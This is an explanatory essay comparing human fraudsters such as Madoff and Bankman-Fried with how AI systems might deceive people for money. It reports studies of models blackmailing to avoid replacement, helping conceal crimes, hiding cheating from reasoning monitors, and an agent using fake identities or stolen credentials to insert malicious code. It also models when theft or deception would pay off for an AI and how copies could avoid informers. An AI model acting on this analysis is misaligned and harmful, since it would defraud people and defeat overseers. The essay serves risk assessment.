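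*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether 16 models, instructed to protect a company's profits, would help their employer cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so consistently. The other four, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT 5.2, resisted. An obedient model would be useful to a human criminal, but following instructions in this way is almost the opposite of pursuing its own aims.

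Agents can also be dishonest in games where nobody has told them to deceive. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a simulated contest said they would do next turn with what they did. Their actions contradicted 44 per cent of declarations when the rules did not permit lying and 65 per cent when they did. Most mismatches were either bluffs, such as threatening an attack that never came, or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 per cent of declarations. This method can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind, so 44 per cent probably overstates intentional deception.

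### Avoiding replacement

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment tests are the best-known evidence that an AI might deceive or threaten people to avoid replacement. Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few options other than blackmail. The results show that some models will resort to blackmail in such circumstances, but not how often those circumstances arise. The results also don't establish that the models valued their own survival. A model may resist replacement because it can't do its job once it is gone, or it may be continuing a story in which blackmail looks like the obvious next step. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations like this when it assessed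 whether agents inside AI companies would attempt harmful actions.

### Resources as a means to almost any end

An AI might commit fraud to get money or computing power without valuing either for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence, because AI systems with very different final goals would converge on some of the same means.

1. An AI system has a goal that it will pursue beyond its present task.
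2. Money, computing power and continued operation would help it achieve almost any such goal.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise this and act on it.
4. Nothing in its goal rules out deception, and the expected gain from deceiving people exceeds the expected cost.
5. Conclusion: the system will try to gain resources by deception.

Opus 4.6's search for a free model is a very small example of the second premise, since the agent sought computing power only to finish its task. 80,000 Hours argues that agents in 2026 might start running on unauthorised computers mainly for this reason. Developers usually give agents limited computing power, and an agent that takes more is more likely to finish the job and earn approval.

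The premises about lasting goals and expected losses are the easiest to dispute. Many goals are modest, and an agent whose only aim is to write a good report has no use for a billion dollars. If it has a 90 per cent chance of success with its ordinary resources and 95 per cent with stolen ones, and discovery means failure, stealing is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below about 5 per cent. An agent that always benefits from more resources, such as one trying to make as much money as possible, could find theft worthwhile at a much higher risk of discovery.

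Most current evidence concerns agents with a task to finish, so it only weakly supports the first premise. Defenders of the argument reply that developers are trying to build agents that pursue goals for months. A long-term goal assigned by a person would satisfy the premise as well as one the AI came up with.

### Bankman-Fried and the 51 per cent bet

Bankman-Fried, who said he planned to give away most of his fortune, is the human case closest to an AI that wants resources without limit. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes prosecutors accusing him of preferring whatever path "maximizes his version of societal value", even at substantial risk to others. His stated motives may have been partly insincere, and he had lied about much else. But Alameda reportedly gave money away even in its early days, when it was borrowing at 50 per cent interest, which would have been an expensive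 way to fake generosity.

He was also nearly risk-neutral, meaning he valued a gamble at its average payoff. Most people do not, because a second million dollars improves their lives less than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that charity is different, since donors could spend many billions on the world's problems before an extra dollar did noticeably less good. He advised students who wanted to earn money for charity to choose paths so ambitious that they would most likely have little or nothing to give. When the economist Tyler Cowen described a hypothetical game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, Bankman-Fried accepted the bet and was willing to keep playing.

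With money, each such bet multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets in which the player stakes everything each time, the expected value is

1.02^10 = 1.22

times the original stake, a gain of 22 per cent. But the player has to win all ten to have anything left, and the chance of that is

0.51^10 = 0.0012

or about 0.1 per cent. One player in 840 ends up with 1,024 times the stake, and the rest have nothing. Each bet raises the average, so a player who cares only about the average never has a reason to stop.

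A fraudster who wants a comfortable life may eventually decide they have enough, but a deceiver who wants as much as possible never will. This may make the deceiver more dangerous while it operates, but also end its fraud sooner. A human who planned to stop after three double-or-nothing bets would have had a 13 per cent chance of leaving with eight times the stake. In a fraud, continuing to bet might mean lending out more customer deposits, or opening another thousand conversations after the last thousand drew complaints.

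An AI running many copies could soften this result. If 1,000 copies each had their own stake and made ten independent bets, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one survived with 1,024 times its stake. But if they all depended on the same cryptocurrency market, a single crash could ruin every copy.

The bet also leaves out the harm to FTX's customers, who owned much of the money at stake. Suppose that losing harms other people by as much as the original stake was worth, so that the outcome counts as −1 instead of 0. The expected value is then 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 1 = 0.53, which is less than the 1 the player keeps by refusing. A risk-neutral person who counted customers' losses should have turned the bet down.

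Another objection to using Bankman-Fried as a model is that an AI need not value resources in proportion to their amount. An AI that valued its wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling was worth the same, would stake only 2 per cent of its money on each 51 per cent bet and would never go broke. One that wanted a fixed sum could be even more cautious. If it started with $1 million, wanted $2 million and bet $10,000 at a time, it would have a 98 per cent chance of reaching its target, after about 4,800 bets on average.

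Such an AI would take less than Bankman-Fried did but would be much more likely to get away with it, especially because it could patiently make thousands of small bets. Nobody knows how a future AI would treat risk. If developers reward a system for its average score, training might make it nearly risk-neutral, but a system trained that way on short tasks might not treat risks to its own survival the same way.

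### What an AI has to lose

Prison takes years of a person's life, and disgrace takes their standing among people whose opinion they value. Shutdown and retraining are the nearest equivalents for an AI, but each would deter it only if certain assumptions hold.

| Penalty | What the offender loses | Assumptions needed for it to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Freedom, income, time with family | The offender thinks about getting caught |
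| Disgrace | Standing with others | The offender has standing and values it |
| Shutdown | The chance to pursue its aims any further | Its aims outlast the task, honesty would keep it running, and no other copy will carry on its work |
| Retraining | Its present aims | It cares whether later versions of itself share those aims |

All four also require the offender to expect a substantial chance of detection. Soltes's executives often failed to think about punishment at all, which limits what longer sentences could have achieved. An AI that did calculate might be easier to deter than they were. If *p* is the chance of detection, *S* is how much of its aim it would achieve by a successful theft and *H* is how much it would achieve honestly, then an AI that is neutral about risk, and that achieves nothing once shut down, gains from stealing when

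(1 − *p*) × *S* > *H*

If undetected deception would achieve all of the AI's aim (*S* = 100 per cent) and honest work would achieve 60 per cent of it (*H* = 60 per cent), the threat of shutdown deters the AI when the chance of detection is above 40 per cent. If its developer plans to replace it next month whatever it does, honest work might achieve only 5 per cent of its aim, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 95 per cent. Developers replace models often, so a threat to shut down dishonest systems may have little effect unless honest ones can expect to continue, or can trust their successors to pursue the same aims.

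The threat of a shutdown next week wouldn't deter an AI that cares only about its score on the present task. It could deter an AI with longer-term aims, but that AI would also have a reason to deceive people who plan to replace it, even if the replacement isn't a punishment. A fear of shutdown strong enough to prevent theft could therefore also lead to blackmail like that seen in Anthropic's tests.

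Severe penalties can also discourage a deceiver from stopping. By the time Madoff's fraud was worth billions, confessing would have meant spending the rest of his life in prison, so he had little to lose by continuing. If a developer shut down every system caught cheating once, a system that had already cheated would be in the same position. A milder response to an early confession would give it a reason to stop.

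Retraining can reduce an AI system's deception without deterring it, because retraining changes the system whether or not it cares about being changed. In the customer-service experiment, training for honesty significantly lowered the rate of lying, and rewarding models for serving the business did not significantly raise it. But Rogero cites research by Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat also became more prone to deception and sabotage. Further training based on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

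Punishing the visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide them. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and developers can use another AI to check that reasoning for plans to cheat. According to Rogero, when developers built this monitoring into the training reward, models could learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so open. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

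A method called inoculation prompting has had more success. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable, so a model that cheats is following instructions instead of learning to break them. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and it has known gaps, but it seems to make cheating less likely to lead to other kinds of deception.

Where AI agents trade with people or with each other, a bad reputation might deter them much as disgrace can deter a human fraudster. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that online marketplaces penalise dishonest agents through their reputations, which requires no access to the model itself. This could work on an agent that needs a good rating to win business, even if its only goal is the next sale. It would be much less effective if the agent could open a new account under another name, since the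 new account would have no reputation to lose.

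## Personal relationships and trust

An account that an AI system opens under a new name has no reputation to lose, but people also have no reason to trust it. How much this hinders an AI deceiver depends on the kind of trust the fraud requires. Rapport is the liking and confidence that grow during conversation, and strangers can develop it within a week. Standing is what a community believes about someone after years of dealing with them or with people who know them. Institutional trust comes from formal checks, such as a regulator's licence, an auditor's signature on the accounts or a bank's verification of identity.

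When somebody asks an awkward question, a fraudster who has only rapport must answer it alone. One with standing can refer the questioner to other people who will vouch in good faith, and one with a licence can point to a public register. Madoff and Bankman-Fried could both be persuasive in person, but their frauds grew so large mainly because other people and institutions vouched for them.

### Madoff's friends, feeder funds and regulators

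Madoff had a distinguished career outside his fraud. According to *The Madoff Case*, an unofficial online account, he started his brokerage in 1960 with $5,000 of savings and built it into one of the largest firms of its kind. He chaired the Nasdaq stock market and sat on committees that advised the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator responsible for supervising him. The genuine brokerage occupied the two floors above the fraud, so visiting clients could see real traders at work.

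Much of the early money Madoff took in came through his father-in-law, an accountant, and two of the accountant's colleagues, Frank Avellino and Michael Bienes. By 1992 Avellino and Bienes had collected about $441 million from some 3,200 people and passed it to Madoff. Other clients came from Jewish charities and country clubs in New York and Florida. Madoff was treasurer of the board of Yeshiva University, and a fellow trustee, Ezra Merkin, ran a fund that held some of the university's money and gave nearly all of the fund's assets to Madoff.

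Merkin's was a feeder fund, which passes its clients' money to another manager. The largest feeder fund, run by the Fairfield Greenwich Group, had about $7 billion with Madoff. Investors in these funds often knew the managers but had never met Madoff. They paid the managers partly to check where the money went, but the managers earned fees only as long as they had something attractive to sell. Through a few such relationships, Madoff got the savings of thousands of people without having to win their trust himself.

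Madoff's standing also affected how the SEC treated him. In its 2009 report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, the SEC Office of Inspector General found no evidence that improper ties to the Madoff family had influenced the staff who examined the firm. The Inspector General also found that the agency had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints over the years, as quoted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

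SEC staff gave Madoff the benefit of the doubt without anyone bribing them. The Inspector General found that they accepted his explanations as plausible even when his answers were evasive or contradictory. In three examinations and two investigations, nobody confirmed with an outside party that his trades existed. Many of the staff were inexperienced, so deference doesn't fully explain these failures. But the SEC was stricter with Avellino and Bienes, two accountants less eminent than Madoff. In 1992 it stopped them from selling unregistered investments, while the examiners who then visited Madoff did not trace the money he used to repay the accountants' clients.

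When prospective clients hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had already examined his firm. An inspection that finds nothing reassures people even if it was shallow, which is a weakness of institutional trust.

### How FTX became respectable in three years

Bankman-Fried had much less time than Madoff to build a reputation. FTX opened in 2019, and by January 2022 its investors valued it at $32 billion. But he began with good credentials and connections. His parents taught law at Stanford, and he had studied at MIT and worked at Jane Street, a well-regarded trading firm. He also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Some of Alameda's first staff and lenders came from the movement, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who lent the firm cryptocurrency.

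Backing from venture investors then made FTX look more trustworthy. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known firms, invested about $214 million, Singapore's state-owned Temasek invested $275 million, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested $95 million. A customer could reasonably assume that such investors had looked closely at the company, and each new investor could assume the same about the previous ones.

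That assumption can make a long list of backers misleading, because the list looks the same whether they checked independently or relied on one another. Suppose ten investors each have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a fraud if they check. If they all check independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If only the first investor checks and the other nine rely on that check, the chance is 70 per cent.

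Bankman-Fried also seemed trustworthy because he asked for regulation and planned to give away his fortune. He testified before Congress about how to regulate cryptocurrency, donated to politicians and set up a charitable fund that promised to give away large sums. It is hard to say how many deposits this brought in, since FTX also advertised heavily and many customers wanted a convenient place to trade.

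FTX shows that a fraudster does not always need decades to build a reputation, at least in a booming industry whose investors are afraid of missing out. But Bankman-Fried's credentials belonged to a real person. An AI deceiver that claimed a degree from MIT would struggle to produce classmates who remembered it.

### How fraud spreads among people who know each other

Affinity fraud spreads through a community whose members trust one another, such as a church, an immigrant group or a profession. The SEC warns that the fraudster often belongs to the group, or pretends to, and enlists its respected members, who may believe the investment is genuine. These members then do most of the persuading.

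Ville Rantala traced this process in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (2019), a study of WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that people could join only if a member invited them. Most members recruited few people or none, and a small number recruited many. Rantala found that this network structure helped the scheme grow and survive. Investors also put in more money when the person who invited them was older, better educated or better paid than they were.

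An AI deceiver would not need to befriend a whole community if it could convince a few well-connected members, and its copies could look for such people in thousands of communities at once. However, these members have a reputation to protect, and their friends will ask who is behind the investment. Hearing that it is someone the member met online would reassure them much less than hearing that it is someone the member knows from a university board, such as Bernie Madoff.

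A fraud can also reduce trust among people who know its victims. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker compared American communities with more and fewer Madoff victims. After the fraud collapsed, people in the more exposed communities withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into banks. Advisers who also offered services that build a relationship, such as financial planning, had smaller withdrawals. Many people in the exposed communities had lost nothing to Madoff, and the researchers concluded that the shock to trust had spread through social networks.

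A large AI fraud might have a similar effect. If people responded by refusing to deal with strangers online, later AI deceivers would find rapport harder to build and less useful. The Madoff evidence also suggests that some people would move their money to institutions they considered safer, which would make those institutions more valuable to impersonate or infiltrate.

### Long-serving employees steal more

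Trust also builds up inside organisations. ACFE asked how long the main perpetrator of each workplace fraud had worked for the victim when the fraud took place.

| Time with the employer | Share of cases | Median loss | A quarter of cases cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 | $240,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 | $494,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 | $984,000 |
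| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 | $1,100,000 |

The median loss is four times as high for perpetrators with more than ten years' service as for those in their first year. One possible reason is that colleagues may trust someone they have known for a decade and stop checking their work, especially if that person has a clean record. Across all lengths of service, 88 per cent of perpetrators had no known fraud charge or conviction, and 85 per cent had no known discipline for fraud.

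Seniority is another explanation for the larger losses caused by long-serving fraudsters, because people who stay tend to be promoted, and the median loss is $475,000 for owners and executives but about $50,000 for ordinary employees. Suppose that 5 per cent of first-year fraudsters are executives, 25 per cent are managers and the rest are ordinary employees, and that the shares among those with over ten years' service are 30, 45 and 25 per cent. Applying ACFE's average loss for each rank gives an average of $1.13 million for the first group and $2.01 million for the second, a ratio of 1.8. The actual ratio of average losses is 3.5. On these invented shares, rank explains only part of the difference, and the rest could come from trust, knowledge of the company's weak points and having had longer to steal.

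A company may trust an AI agent sooner than it would a new employee. A company that installs a widely used model relies on the model's record at other companies, and may give it access to the payment system on its first day. The agent then has a trusted employee's access but no personal relationships, so it can't count on favours from colleagues, such as approving an odd payment because an old friend asked for it.

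### Seven days with a person and an AI

The best direct evidence on rapport comes from the trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. Each was told to get to know two partners by text message over seven days, as part of a study of how people form relationships online. Participants did not know that one partner was a person and the other an AI agent. Both partners followed a similar plan for building trust, based on scammers' playbooks, and kept the conversation platonic.

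At the end of the week, participants rated both partners on three standard questionnaires. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 7 of 1,000 such experiments. Participants also sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages. One participant called it a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive".

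The AI did best on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). The results for reliability (p = 0.076) and for a scale of trust in online settings (p = 0.085) also favoured the AI, but could more easily be due to chance. The distinction between emotional trust and reliability matters for fraud because a person can enjoy someone's company without thinking them reliable, and reliability is closer to what an investor needs to believe about a fund manager.

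On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 46 per cent agreed when the AI asked and 18 per cent agreed when the human asked, which corresponds to ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant, but a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many participants installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle game, which some people may have wanted less.

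The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training who took part during their normal working hours, and experienced fraudsters might have done much better. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment could not show whether an AI would keep a stranger's interest without that rule. No money was at stake. On the other hand, Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants were probably more used to digital technology than typical victims, who might be easier to deceive.

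The experiment makes it plausible that an AI can build rapport at least as well as a lightly trained person. It provides little evidence about whether an AI could persuade the victim to hand over savings. Real gangs leave that step to senior staff, who have to improvise and respond to resistance immediately.

### Persuading people to give money away

A much larger study did involve real money, though very little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. Three of the four experiments measured how much people's political opinions changed. The AI models beat members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions.

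In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and some to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for that charity for seven years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

Giving 21 pence more to a famous charity is very different from entrusting $100,000 to a stranger. The participants were giving from a bonus they had only just received, and they had probably heard of the charity. They had to believe that it would use the money well, but they did not have to trust the AI with it. The result shows what an AI can add when people already trust the institution receiving the money, as they would if a deceiver successfully impersonated a charity or a bank.

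The AI's advantage comes from writing quickly and making many claims, which may also limit its use in fraud. The models wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and only tied with specially coached debaters. An AI posing as a human friend would have to write within similar limits. It would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and therefore more persuasive than most fraudsters.

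Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This would help a deceiver during the conversation, but the victim can still discover that a claim is inaccurate by checking it later.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new gift. A quick theft requires the victim to stay persuaded for only a few minutes, but Madoff needed his clients to stay convinced for years. An AI could keep talking to its victims, though the study did not test whether repeated conversations maintain the effect.

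Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts. Victims already know and trust a fraudster who has standing among them.

### A stranger in an open-source project

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to win the trust of real people who could inspect what it offered. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, decided to solve the exercise by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and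 propose changes to.

A maintainer, one of the people who look after such a project, has to approve each change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used these to press one maintainer to accept its code. According to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Willison, one account posed as another human user endorsing the change. The maintainer refused.

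A bystander, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas named Demir, had already noticed the problem and posted a warning on the project's page, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Two other users replied with detailed explanations of why he was wrong, but he stood by his warning. He later told Reuters that he had thought he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me".

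Demir believed the agent was a person but still did not trust it, because he could inspect the code and the accounts had no reputation strong enough to outweigh what he saw there. Personas that vouch for a deceiver can work on a target who looks only at what the deceiver shows them, but they did not help much against Demir, who had independent evidence.

One refusal doesn't show that such attempts usually fail. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them from this one line of activity. It warns that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The agent was trying to finish its exercise, so the case isn't evidence that it wanted money or power.

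Patient human deception had worked much better in a similar setting. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a small program that many Linux systems rely on. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the tired volunteer in charge was too slow, and he gradually shared control with Jia Tan. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a back door, which a Microsoft engineer discovered by chance within weeks. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name.

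Jia Tan apparently never needed to meet anyone. Someone with a false identity can earn standing in a community that judges people by their work and rarely asks who they are, and an AI agent that writes good code could presumably do the same. This would mainly take time and useful work, and an AI could do that work for many projects at once.

An AI using a stolen identity avoids even that wait. Bansal's *Rogue AI Agent Infiltrates Fedora Project, Merges Malicious Code via Compromised Credentials* summarises a case in which an AI agent operated through the account of a developer at Fedora, a version of Linux. The agent reassigned bug reports, wrote plausible replies and persuaded a maintainer to accept a questionable change to the installer. The summary is brief, and the full extent of the agent's actions is unclear. If the summary is right, the agent got its code accepted by using an established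 developer's account, while Mythos 5's newly invented contributors had failed.

### Borrowing somebody else's trust

The Fedora case is an example of borrowed trust, which a deceiver gets by impersonating, recruiting or being deployed by someone people already trust. Borrowing trust is the most promising way for an AI to make up for having no past of its own.

Impersonation can bring in large sums. Fraudsters took $25 million using the deepfake of a finance chief in Hong Kong, and a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, got more than $120 million from Google and Facebook between 2013 and 2015 without any deepfakes. He registered a company in Latvia under the same name as a Taiwanese hardware supplier to both companies, then sent them forged invoices and contracts. The staff who paid had good reason to trust the supplier and did not need to like or even know the person writing to them.

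A deceiver who impersonates someone gets only the relationship that person already has with the victim. Google expected invoices from its supplier, so a forged invoice could succeed. A request from the same supplier to manage Google's cash reserves would have seemed bizarre. The real supplier could also expose the fraud at any time by asking why Google hadn't paid it. Impersonation is therefore better suited to diverting payments than to running a fraudulent fund for twenty years.

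A human front man could last longer. He could have a real career, meet investors, sign documents and pass a background check, while the AI did the work behind him. He wouldn't need to know that the business was a fraud. The managers of Madoff's feeder funds brought him clients, and many said afterwards that he had deceived them too. An AI that appeared to have an excellent trading strategy might attract a fund manager in the same way.

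Such a manager would bring the AI more than charm could, but he would also want to know which bank held the assets and who audited the accounts. Madoff held his clients' assets himself and used an accounting firm with one active accountant. His feeder funds accepted both arrangements from a former chairman of Nasdaq, but they might well have refused them from an unknown software business.

An AI can also benefit from the reputation of the company that deploys it. A customer who asks the assistant in a bank's app where to invest already trusts the bank, so the assistant needs no career, friends or licence of its own. A developer's chatbot benefits from its developer's reputation in the same way. If it has also given someone good advice every day for five years, as it may have, it has honestly earned something close to standing with that person.

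This route gives an AI great influence over what people do with their money, but not immediate possession of it. A payment made through a bank's app normally goes to an account the bank knows about. To profit, the assistant would have to steer customers towards an outside account that it controlled, and the same suspicious payee would then appear on many customers' statements. One scandal could also destroy trust in every copy of the model, even if most of them had behaved honestly.

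### Receiving money without an identity

Banks normally have to verify their customers' identities, which is a problem for an AI with no legal identity. Cryptocurrency removes part of that problem. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that anyone can create an address for receiving cryptocurrency by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. No bank has to approve the address, and ordinarily no authority can freeze it or reverse a payment to it.

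Owners who want to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money face identity checks again, because regulated exchanges have to identify their customers. Marino and Juels point out that some exchanges enforce these rules badly. An AI might also avoid the exchanges by buying computing power directly from a supplier that accepts cryptocurrency. Lacking an identity would then be less of an obstacle for an AI that wants servers than for a human who wants a house.

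A cryptocurrency address lets a deceiver receive money, but it doesn't give the victim a reason to send it. Romance-baiting scammers already use cryptocurrency, but they spend weeks building trust before they mention it.

Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and move cryptocurrency automatically, might replace some of that trust. Nobody can normally alter the program once it is running, so investors can trust it to pay out as written without trusting its author. Marino and Juels imagine an AI agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Human fraudsters have already tried this. In 2022 the SEC alleged that Forsage, a pyramid scheme built on smart contracts, had raised more than $300 million from millions of people. The code passed later investors' money to earlier ones, as it was written to do. But Forsage also had human founders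 and a team of promoters who recruited investors on social media, so it is uncertain how much the code would have raised without them.

An AI has also attracted investors without hiding what it was. In 2024 people gave an AI agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing the cryptocurrency $GOAT. The agent promoted it online, and its holding rose to more than $1 million on paper, though such a holding may be hard to sell at that price. This was publicity rather than fraud, and the novelty of an AI with its own currency probably attracted buyers. Still, the case suggests that some people will put money into an asset without knowing or caring who is behind it, especially during a craze.

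### How far rapport can go

Rapport gets less reliable as the sums rise, because a larger sum makes it more worthwhile to check. Suppose a check costs a victim *k* in fees and trouble, the victim thinks there is a probability *q* of fraud, and the check would prevent the loss. A victim who weighs up the costs will check a payment of *X* when

*q* × *X* > *k*

If a check costs $500 and the victim sees a 1 per cent chance of fraud, it is worth checking any payment above $50,000. If a warm friendship lowers the suspected chance to 0.1 per cent, the threshold rises to $500,000. Rapport can therefore deter checks even on quite large payments, but if somebody does check, it gives them no evidence that the deceiver is legitimate. A check on Madoff, by contrast, would have found a registered firm, a famous career and hundreds of satisfied clients.

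Real victims are less methodical, and a fraudster can make them feel they have checked. In romance-baiting scams, the gangs often let victims withdraw some money early, which looks like proof that the investment is real. Gressel and colleagues report that losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. So fraudsters can already take one person's life savings by building rapport and backing it up with a fake trading platform and a few real payments. An AI as good as the gangs' senior staff at the final step could presumably take as much.

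An AI that took $100,000 from each victim would need 175,000 victims to match the $17.5 billion that Madoff's customers lost. It would need 70,000 to match the $7 billion that Madoff got through his relationship with one firm, Fairfield Greenwich. Pension funds, universities and other large investors control much more money than most individuals, but they usually have committees, lawyers and rules that require documents. These checks are often poor, as FTX's investors discovered, but even poor checks require a company, audited accounts and people who will attend meetings, and an AI can't supply those just by being good at conversation.

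An AI deceiver with no established reputation is therefore best placed to take up to a few hundred thousand dollars from each of many individuals. If it successfully impersonates someone, it can steal tens of millions at once, as long as the payment resembles one the victim already expected to make. To be entrusted with billions of dollars for many years, it would probably need respected people or institutions to vouch for it, or need to have first built trust through a long, honest record of its own.

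## Accomplices, informers and records

A human who wants to steal on a large scale usually needs people to work for them or vouch for them, because a fraud that one person can run alone tends to be small. Those people can expose the fraud. An AI deceiver could use copies of itself instead, which might be more loyal than human helpers, but its work may also leave a much fuller record.

### Helpers and tips

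In ACFE's survey of workplace frauds, the median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud, $125,000 when two did and $324,000 when three or more did. The gain per person rises less, if at all. Two people sharing $125,000 equally would get $62,500 each, and six sharing $324,000 would get $54,000 each, about the same as someone working alone.

The losses may have been larger for reasons other than collusion. Companies that handle large sums often have one employee approve a payment and another make it, so a thief there needs a partner. Examiners may also investigate a large loss more thoroughly and so find more of the people involved.

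Suppose each helper has a 2 per cent chance a year of telling someone who can stop the fraud. A fraud with five helpers then has a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten years without a leak, and one with 20 helpers has about a 2 per cent chance. Yet in ACFE's data, frauds by three or more people typically lasted as long as those by one. Either accomplices seldom talk, or their help in evading checks makes up for the risk that they will.

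Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and customers and suppliers almost a third. Most of the employees were presumably honest colleagues who noticed something odd, not accomplices. Such colleagues could still report an AI agent that stole from its employer with the help of copies of itself, and angry customers could still report an AI that ran fake shops.

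### Who talked about FTX and Madoff

Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues quickly turned against him. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, pleaded guilty within six weeks of the bankruptcy, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, did so in February 2023. All three testified at the trial. Ellison later received a two-year sentence, and Wang and Singh avoided prison. Aaronson, in *The Tragedy of SBF*, thinks testimony from the inner circle doomed Bankman-Fried. Adam Yedidia testified that he had asked Bankman-Fried about $8 billion in missing customer deposits during a tennis match.

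This testimony helped convict Bankman-Fried, but it came too late to stop the fraud. No evidence has emerged that any of these insiders went to the authorities before FTX collapsed. Someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet to the news site that published it, but the source has never come forward.

Madoff's staff kept quiet for even longer. His deputy, Frank DiPascali, pleaded guilty in 2009 and testified against five colleagues, and a jury convicted all five in 2014. According to the SEC, two programmers who produced false records for the fund told Madoff in 2006 that they would stop. Madoff told DiPascali to pay them whatever it took to keep them quiet. Each got a pay rise of about 25% and a bonus of more than $60,000, which were small sums for a fund that held billions of dollars.

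Madoff's sons, who worked in his genuine trading business, were the first people to report him after hearing the truth from him. He confessed to them on 10 December 2008, they contacted the authorities through a lawyer that evening, and the FBI arrested him the next morning. By then the fund was almost out of cash.

The most persistent informer was Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst whose employer wanted to offer a product like Madoff's. He compared Madoff's reported returns with what the market made possible and concluded that Madoff could not be earning them honestly. He repeatedly warned the SEC between 2000 and 2008, including in a memo titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". He did not rely on a source inside the firm, so even perfectly loyal accomplices would not have protected Madoff from him.

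### Copies instead of accomplices

Anyone who recruits a human accomplice has to reveal the crime first, and a person who refuses still knows about it. An AI system that can start new copies of itself doesn't have to search for recruits. The copies may share its aims, and they have no families to protect or prison sentences to reduce by confessing.

Copies of a model share their training but may have different aims. Much of what an AI agent tries to do comes from its instructions, so a copy that screens payments for a bank might catch another copy posing as a customer. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

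Context also affects whether models report wrongdoing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, when told to take initiative and shown evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, would often take drastic steps such as emailing the police and journalists. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested several models and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex. In *I must delete the evidence*, most of the models tested often helped to conceal crimes when told to. An AI deceiver that wrote its copies' instructions could choose the wording least likely to produce an informer.

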